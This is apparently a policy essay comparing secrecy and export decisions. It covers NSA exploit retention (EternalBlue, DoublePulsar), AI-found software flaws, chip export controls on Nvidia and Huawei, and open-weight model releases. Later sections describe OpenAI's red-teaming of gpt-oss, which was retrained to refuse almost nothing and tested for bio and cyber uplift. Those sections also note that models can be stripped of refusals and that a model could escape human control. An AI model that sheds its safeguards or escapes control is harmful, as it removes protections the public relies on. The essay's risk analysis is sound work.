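EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a computer across a network without the user doing anything. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years and had gathered much intelligence with it. Some had worried about what would happen if the NSA lost control of it, and the agency had discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw.

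The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning that EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting it, was no longer secret, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On May 12, the WannaCry worm used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking users' files and demanding payment. British hospitals canceled thousands of appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. In June, attackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage. The same governments linked those attackers to the Russian military.

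No public evidence shows that anyone else had independently found the EternalBlue flaw before the leak. At RAND's rate, a flaw has a 75% chance of going five years without anyone else finding it, so it would not be surprising if nobody had. The NSA may have been right that nobody else would discover the flaw, but the harm happened because somebody took the finished exploit.

WannaCry spread two months after a patch was available for the flaw it exploited, because many organisations had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them years rather than weeks to do so. It would not have protected everyone, since some computers are never patched. The NSA would also have lost the intelligence it gathered through the flaw.

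A related case is stronger evidence against NOBUS. In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group linked to China, had been using a version of an NSA tool called DoublePulsar since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published the tool. DoublePulsar is a back door that lets an attacker return to a computer after breaking in. Buckeye installed it with its own exploit, which relied on two Windows flaws. Some NSA exploits in the later leak, though not EternalBlue, used one of these flaws. The other was unknown until Symantec reported it to Microsoft in 2018.

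Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely reconstructed the tool from network traffic it recorded during an NSA attack. Buckeye's version differed from the leaked one and worked on newer versions of Windows, so the group had not simply received the Shadow Brokers' files early. In 2021 another security company, Check Point, reported that a different Chinese group had copied an NSA exploit for Windows and used it for about two years before Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2017. In both cases the NSA's advantage had ended long before the fix.

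### Rediscovery, theft and capture

A rival can learn of a secret flaw by finding it, stealing the exploit from the agency, or catching the exploit in use. The rediscovery studies measure only the chance of finding it. RAND's interviewees did not believe that any of their exploits had stopped working because of a customer's use or a leak, but developers seldom learn what customers do with their work.

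The chance of theft depends on the agency's security, and one theft can expose the whole collection. Suppose an agency with 50 flaws has a 5% chance each year of losing them all. Theft would then add an average loss of 2.5 flaws a year, nearly as many as the agency would lose to rediscovery at RAND's rate. Herr and colleagues noted that only one of five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' leak had already been found by someone else and patched. They warned against treating this as a general rate, but it suggests that the theft exposed flaws that rediscovery had not.

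The risk that a target will capture an exploit grows each time the exploit is used. If each operation carries a 1% chance of capture, a hundred operations carry a 63% chance. An agency will tend to use its best exploits most, and against targets with skilled defenders, so the most valuable flaws may be the most exposed. The charter's wording about hostile actors learning of a flaw is broad enough to include theft and capture. To estimate the risk of either, the board would need the NSA to be frank about its own security and operations.

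### China's reporting rule

Since September 2021, a Chinese regulation has required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them. It also bars researchers from publishing details before a fix is ready, except in special cases, and from sending unpublished details abroad to anyone except the maker. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after one of its researchers told an American software foundation about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used program, without promptly telling the ministry.

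Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that an office of China's main civilian intelligence agency had access to the reports. Microsoft had suggested in 2022 that the rule probably contributed to Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days. This is plausible but hard to prove, since the same groups were also becoming more skilled.

The rule makes some rediscoveries more dangerous to the United States. When a researcher reports a flaw only to the software's maker, the maker usually repairs it and rivals gain little. But if the maker has to tell Beijing within two days and takes 30 days to release a repair, Chinese intelligence could have the flaw for four weeks while users remain exposed. An American agency that has been keeping the same flaw secret may not know that a rival now has it.

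### How AI changes the chance of rediscovery

The 2017 studies describe a time when skilled people did most of the searching. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit flaws largely without human help. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* reports that it found flaws up to 27 years old that human experts and millions of automated tests had missed. A flaw that had survived for decades used to look like a good candidate for NOBUS, but its age is now much weaker evidence that it will stay hidden.

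*How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and repaired them. In 2017, Schneier and his co-authors studied a sample that contained 472 serious Firefox flaws from five years. The two numbers are not directly comparable because only three of the 271 flaws warranted an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026). Mozilla has often grouped several flaws found by its own staff into one entry, so the low count does not show that the rest were harmless.

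Any agency that relied on one of those 271 flaws has lost it, and the public is safer. The Firefox result shows how quickly a defender with a strong model can remove flaws from one product. It is not a rediscovery rate, because nobody has published how many of the flaws someone else already knew about.

AI probably also makes different people more likely to find the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggested that the rediscovery rate they measured was low partly because exploit developers and public researchers used different methods and looked for different flaws. If both groups now give the same code to similar models, their findings are more likely to overlap. At an illustrative rediscovery rate of 30% a year, a flaw would have a 91% chance of being rediscovered within 6.9 years, and a stock of 50 flaws would lose 15 a year.

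Joyce, now a security consultant, wrote in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) that adversaries would have the same abilities in perhaps six months and certainly within eighteen. He gave no evidence for these dates. If he was right, a board that decided in April 2026 to keep a flaw secret would have only one yearly review before rivals could search for flaws as well as Mythos. The board would do better to let such decisions expire after a few months.

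### The 2026 clearinghouse

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate searches for flaws, check reports and help distribute fixes. Companies take part voluntarily. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it launched on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle.

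The Gold Eagle clearinghouse is designed on the assumption that different people often find the same flaws. An official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* said it would stop people wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities". The White House also listed reducing duplicate scanning among the clearinghouse's aims, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

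The order does not mention the equities process, so it is unclear whether an intelligence agency could use a flaw that a company reports to Gold Eagle before the maker repairs it. Companies that suspect an agency could do so may report flaws only to the maker. China avoids that problem by requiring companies to report flaws to the government, but those companies cannot choose whether intelligence agencies use them.

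The order also invites AI developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA could use that time to look for flaws. But any flaw it found this way would be a poor one to keep secret, because the partners could run the same model on the same code within weeks.

Gold Eagle also creates a new target for theft. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in disclosing flaws, asked in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) why anyone would attack more than a thousand software projects "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The Record reported in July that Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to pass on flaws without leaks. Slow handling would make a theft worse because each flaw would stay in the database longer. Moussouris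 doubted that the Carnegie Mellon centre that receives the reports had enough analysts, and without more money, reports could wait weeks or months.

Faster handling also matters because repairs came an average of seven days after exploits, according to a March finding by the security company Mandiant, cited by Cybersecurity Dive. Attackers can also use AI to turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit within minutes. Disclosure still protects people who install repairs quickly, but it is riskier than it was in 2017 for those who do not, such as operators of old industrial equipment.

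Gold Eagle could provide the rediscovery rate that equities boards have lacked. Its staff have to record when two parties report the same flaw so that they can remove duplicates. They could publish the share of duplicates and the time between reports without naming the flaws. The sample would be incomplete. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting to makers first and to use the clearinghouse only for flaws that need national coordination. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

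## Supercomputers and AI chips sold abroad

A country that already builds fast computers can still gain from buying more of them, whereas a rival gains little from hearing a secret it already knows. In the 1990s the United States had to decide which supercomputers to sell to countries such as China and Russia, and in 2025 and 2026 it had to decide which AI chips to sell to China. Officials therefore had to estimate whether a buyer could get computers or chips elsewhere, how many it could get, and how good they were.

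### The computer thresholds of 1996

Export officials rated supercomputers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating is a maximum calculated from the design, so a computer may run much more slowly on a real problem. In January 1996 the Clinton administration raised the export limits and sorted countries into four tiers, changes that GAO described in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998).

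| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Many in Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Russia, China, India and others | From 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons users, above 7,000 for civilians |
| 4 | Countries that Washington linked to terrorism | Exports essentially prohibited |

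The administration relied heavily on *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense departments had commissioned. In it, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) concluded that American computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that the same would be true of 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. They argued that manufacturers lose track of a model about two years after it goes on open sale, when customers start replacing their machines. Buyers could also add processors without the manufacturer's help, or link many ordinary computers into a cluster.

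This was mainly a claim about American machines leaking abroad, rather than about foreign availability, the test that software companies invoked over encryption.

### GAO's criticism

GAO found no evidence or analysis behind the study's conclusion that these computers were uncontrollable. Goodman and his colleagues had called the cost of controlling them intolerable without calculating it. They estimated that tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines.

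The departments had also asked what countries of concern could do with such computers, but the study discussed only American military uses. Goodman said the government had not collected enough data on those countries. The Energy Department finished its own assessment in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. It concluded that China's nuclear programme could benefit most from fast computers, especially under a ban on test explosions, and that personal computers were adequate for a beginner's simple bomb.

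Officials could not explain the 2,000 MTOPS limit for military users either. If nobody could control machines below 4,000 MTOPS, requiring a licence at 2,000 would achieve little.

GAO then checked the foreign suppliers. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, and one German and one British company competed mostly within Europe. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls similar to the American ones, and only the German company reported sales to specific tier 3 countries. China's own machines probably reached about 2,500 MTOPS, though China had announced one of 13,000 that American officials could not confirm. India's machines reached about 2,000, and an Energy Department official thought Russia had never built anything faster than that. American manufacturers told GAO that they had lost no sales to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries.

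The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. But in its annual report to Congress that March, the department had written that "the key to effective export controls is setting control levels above foreign availability."

GAO was right that the study lacked evidence, but GAO's survey of foreign makers did not refute the argument about leaks. Some of GAO's other findings supported that argument. One company sold computers to foreign firms that resold them to users the company could not identify, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty after 17 computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. But those sales came after export controls were relaxed, when exporters had to screen most buyers themselves.

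The study was also right about the direction of the technology. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, that was fast enough to be restricted by the export limits. By 2002 the limit for tier 3 countries was 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. These later advances do not show that machines of 7,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1997. In the 21 months after the change, American companies sent 77 supercomputers to China without individual licences, and China could not have bought machines of that quality elsewhere, or built them itself, as easily.

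### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI developers use. The US government has barred it from selling its best chips to China since October 2022, so Nvidia designed a weaker one, the H20, to stay within the limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October.

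On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25% of the proceeds. On January 15, 2026, the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for such sales and began considering each case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes the government's 25% as a tariff.

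The new rule also capped the total computing power an exporter could send to China at half of what it shipped to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Federal Register text required an outside laboratory to test every shipment before it left the country.

### Whether Huawei's chips were close

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, makes AI chips called Ascend. In April 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said China was "right behind us". In June Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said its chips were still a generation behind American ones. Both men had reasons to say so, since Huang was arguing against export controls and Ren had little to gain from alarming the officials who wrote them.

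American officials justified the H200 decision with an estimate of Huawei's strength. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that they thought Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of linked chips, performed about as well as Nvidia's equivalent. The table compares single chips, using Nvidia's published figures and, for Huawei, estimates from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
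|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 780 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, in the GB200 system | About 2,500 | 8.0 |

The 910C does about five times as much arithmetic as the H20 but reads its memory more slowly. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic, while memory speed often matters more when the model answers users. An official could therefore truthfully say either that Huawei had far surpassed the H20 or that it had not yet caught up, depending on the measure.

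The comparison changes again when chips are linked. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 of its 910C chips and can do about 300,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's system links 72 Blackwell chips and can do about 180,000 trillion. Huawei's system is faster on paper, but it uses more than five times as many chips and, by SemiAnalysis's estimate, about four times as much electricity. Goodman and colleagues warned in 1995 that buyers could make up for weaker machines by linking them. Linking works only for buyers with enough machines and electricity.

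### How many chips Huawei could make

Estimates of Huawei's chip output differed even more than estimates of the chips' quality. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress one estimate of output, and SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg published others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, compared Huawei's total computing power with Nvidia's.

| Date | Source | Estimate |
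|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kessler | Capacity for at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 |
| September 2025 | SemiAnalysis | About 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 |
| September 2025 | Bloomberg, on Huawei's plans | About 600,000 910Cs in 2026 |
| December 2025 | American officials, reported by Bloomberg | A few million 910Cs in 2026 |
| December 2025 | McGuire | 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, falling to 2% in 2027 |

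Some of the disagreement arises because some people counted dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, while others counted finished chips. Each 910C contains two dies, so the die count is twice as high. Huawei had also obtained a large stock of dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through intermediaries, and could turn these into chips without making new dies.

Huawei's 910C output mattered a great deal for the H200 decision. A 910C does about 79% as much arithmetic as an H200, so 600,000 of them would equal about 474,000 H200s. If Huawei made that many in a year and Nvidia sold China 500,000 H200s, Nvidia's sales would roughly double China's new supply. If Huawei made three million, the same sales would add only about a fifth.

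The estimate of a few million was probably too high, because Huawei was unlikely to have enough memory for that many chips. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. A 910C uses eight stacks, so three million 910Cs would need 24 million stacks. SemiAnalysis expected China's leading memory maker to produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 910Cs. Huawei also had a limited stock of imported memory, bought before Washington restricted sales in December 2024. In November 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own brand without naming the supplier.

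Software also widened the gap. Developers have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's software system, CUDA, and have to adapt them to run on Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. It still used Huawei's chips to run the model. Counting chips or their theoretical operations doesn't measure this difference.

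### Who benefited from each estimate

Huang had valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, so Nvidia had a large financial stake in the argument that controls were pointless. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Huang also argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, and that licensed sales preserved American influence. The protected-market argument depends on Huawei still needing customers and time to catch up, so it is strongest if Huawei is behind. In that case, each Nvidia chip also helps Chinese developers most.

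The government would also receive $2.5 billion from $10 billion of H200 sales. That is small compared with the federal budget, but it gave the administration a reason to prefer an estimate that made the sales look harmless.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed selling China either powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that would use the chips, so it also had a commercial interest in preventing the sales. McGuire opposed the sales too, citing Huawei's low output, because a country short of chips gains most from being able to buy them.

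Smuggling is better evidence than any of these arguments, because people rarely smuggle what they can easily buy at home. For years Huang had said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

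### What buyers and suppliers did in 2026

Chinese chipmakers took much of Nvidia's market in China. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two companies were set to dominate sales of chips for AI servers. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expected foreign companies to keep a tenth of the market. On November 17 Nvidia said it would ship no more licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). It still forecast record revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, with nothing from data-centre chip sales to China (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026).

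These sales figures are weak evidence that Huawei's chips were as good as Nvidia's. The Chinese government was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, and the US government limited what Nvidia could offer. A Chinese company might buy Huawei's Ascend chips because it preferred them, or because it could not get anything else.

Huawei's own announcements are more informative. In September it moved up the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the chip would go on sale in 2027 and that Huawei still trailed Nvidia's best. In early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT to find their own HBM, according to *Huawei claims it has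 designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026). A shortage shows that Huawei could not replace everything Chinese developers wanted from Nvidia, but not how many chips it made.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in a data centre abroad. BIS issued guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming that exporters needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). This requirement did not cover chips in data centres that Chinese companies rented from other owners.

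A rule that took effect on November 19 covers many of those. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

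The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. The rule adds linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them.

Like MTOPS, this measure describes a machine's theoretical performance. Enforcement may be harder than in the 1990s, when GAO found that inspectors could confirm where a supercomputer was but not what its owner used it for. Knowing a chip's location is even less informative when the chip is rented, because the user may be in another country and the operator may not know who ultimately owns the customer.

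BIS (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing controls. That reasoning does not depend on how good Huawei's chips are, but if they were plentiful and as good as Nvidia's, Chinese companies would have much less reason to rent Nvidia's.

### The chip provisions before Congress

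On December 8 a senior House Republican released a defence bill with further restrictions. It would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, make companies track their chips and require the Commerce Department to license remote access, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). A few days earlier, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) explained that Washington would still consider licences case by case for the H200, which is a generation older.

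The bill also includes the MATCH Act, which would push American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. McGuire said that negotiators had softened it, but that it would still stop exports of several important tools. The ban on Blackwell would keep China from legally buying the best American chips, and the tool restrictions would lengthen the time it needs to make comparable ones. The House had not yet voted when the text came out.

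## Publishing the weights of AI models

Export controls on chips can slow the training of new AI models, but they cannot stop a company from publishing a model it has already trained. A developer that publishes a model's weights, its trained parameters, cannot take them back. Websites that host a model can remove it, which deters many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but people who already have copies can keep and share them. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or make them install corrections.

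Developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers and sells access can block a customer or withdraw the model. Wrongly judging a release harmless is therefore a more lasting mistake when the weights are published. Developers who publish weights usually argue that the release adds little to what people can already do.

### GPT-2

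In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent passages of text. It published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others or automate abuse. It released the next two in May and August and the largest in November, a schedule described by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, by the count of Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

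OpenAI acknowledged from the start that some other researchers could reproduce the model. By November it thought that keeping the largest version secret would no longer work, since "motivated actors can still replicate results even if we choose not to release." OpenAI had made replication easier by describing the method and publishing smaller versions.

Students had already shown how short the lead time was. A student at the Technical University of Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, partly to show that it could be done. Both knew that the method worked, so their speed is weak evidence of how long others would have taken without the announcement.

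OpenAI also looked for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no sign that they had the skill or plans to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that states and sophisticated criminal groups were much harder to monitor, so OpenAI had its best evidence about the people least able to do harm. The researchers also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

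### The marginal risk framework

In February 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to judge what open models add to existing dangers. Some of them worked for Meta and Hugging Face, companies that publish or host open models. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
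2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with existing tools or with closed models.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia. Assessing marginal risk can also show that a release is harmful. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from open image models, which people were adapting to make fake sexual pictures of particular women and girls. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low.

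They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they added that an incomplete study might still be right about the danger. But if a developer may publish until someone proves that the release adds risk, missing evidence favours release, whereas under the Defense Department's 1966 rule it favoured secrecy.

The finding about software flaws shows how quickly such a judgment can become outdated. It was based on the assumption that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and in early 2024 there was no evidence that attackers had used open models to find flaws. Two years later, AI models were finding hundreds of flaws in a single browser. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot undo that decision if it later revises its estimate of the risk.

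The US government adopted the same approach that summer. An executive order by President Biden required the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on open models. Its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* used a marginal risk analysis and concluded that the government should not restrict the publication of weights, according to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report instead recommended monitoring, including measuring how long open models take to match the leading closed ones, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The government could restrict publication later if the evidence justified it.

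That lag could give officials some warning. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability and open models are six months behind, officials have about six months to prepare. But they would have to act before a developer published an open model with that ability, because later restrictions could not recall it.

### Many small steps

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that developers may compare each release with the last one, so small increases can accumulate. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 1% a year without AI, and each new open model raises the existing chance by a tenth. A reviewer who accepts any increase below 15% will approve every model, and the yearly chance will reach 2.6% after ten releases and 6.7% after twenty.

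A fixed baseline would prevent this. If the reviewer compares every model with the original 1% and refuses any that would raise the chance above 2%, the eighth release fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommended setting a stable limit for tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it a "slippery slope" for developers to justify an open release by comparing it with their own previous one. The problem is worse with open models because they stay in the baseline permanently, whereas a closed model can be removed from it if its owner withdraws the model.

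Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the world before AI, can overstate the effect of a single release. Suppose seven developers have published models, and an eighth has one exactly as capable as the seventh's. The eighth model looks dangerous against that baseline, but refusing to publish it would protect hardly anyone. Comparison with existing models is better for deciding whether one release matters, while the fixed baseline is better for deciding whether the total risk has become intolerable. If it has, refusing one more release is not enough, and somebody has to strengthen defences.

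*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Its review found company safety policies inconsistent about this.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before the release. Earlier developers had mostly tested whether the released version of a model refused harmful requests, but a determined attacker would retrain the model before using it.

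They imagined an attacker with expert staff and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no requests, which didn't make it less capable. Then they trained one version to solve biology problems using a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles like those used in competitions.

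They compared the results with three open Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which its policy requires stronger safeguards.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss scored slightly above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the others. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, and no model could break through the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not greatly advance it. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

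OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the decision to retrain gpt-oss and not the Chinese models worked against it, because the researchers probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with the Chinese models. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence that a release adds little, because OpenAI can block people who misuse o3. It is more useful as a check on absolute risk, since o3 was below the "High" level.

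The margins between models are also a poor guide to how dangerous the models are. On one of the biology tests, the best open and closed models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level without any obvious jump, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well.

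### The export rule of January 2025

In its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time would have required licences to export the weights of some AI models. The rule did not apply to published weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, except those less powerful than the best open model.

This was a foreign availability test that updated automatically. A single open release could raise the threshold for everyone, so the test didn't require surveys of foreign products like those of the 1990s. At first the exemption had no effect, because the largest open model, Meta's Llama 3.1, had taken only about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train.

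The rule wrote the shifting baseline into law. Any developer, including a Chinese one, could have loosened American controls by publishing a stronger model, whether or not the total risk was tolerable. The number of training operations was also an imperfect measure of capability, as MTOPS had been for supercomputers. Within days of the rule's publication, DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model with far fewer training operations than the threshold.

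In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule before companies had to comply, and write a replacement. It objected that the rule burdened American companies and offended the countries placed in its second tier. The test based on open models was not the reason for the decision, and how it would have worked in practice remains unknown.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

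Some AI companies have written a similar test into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies considered, or appeared to consider, what competitors' models could already do.

| Company | Policy in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a competitor has a model at the "High" or "Critical" level without comparable ones |
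| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if a competitor passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without it |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open models |
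| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

OpenAI's clause sets four conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the competitor's model is dangerous and poorly protected, announce the change publicly, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

These policies are changing. Anthropic replaced its 2025 policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI welcomed Anthropic's honesty in the rewrite about what one company can do alone, but worried that others would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI began rewriting its policy in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting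 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The reasoning behind the clauses is sound if anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, because a terrorist refused by OpenAI can use that model instead. But this assumes that the terrorist knows about the other model and can easily switch to it, and that two models together are no more useful than one. Williams and colleagues doubt that these assumptions always hold.

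The argument that releasing a model adds little risk if rivals already have the same capability fails for accidents. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more harm as more people use it, even if a competitor's chatbot is just as bad. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

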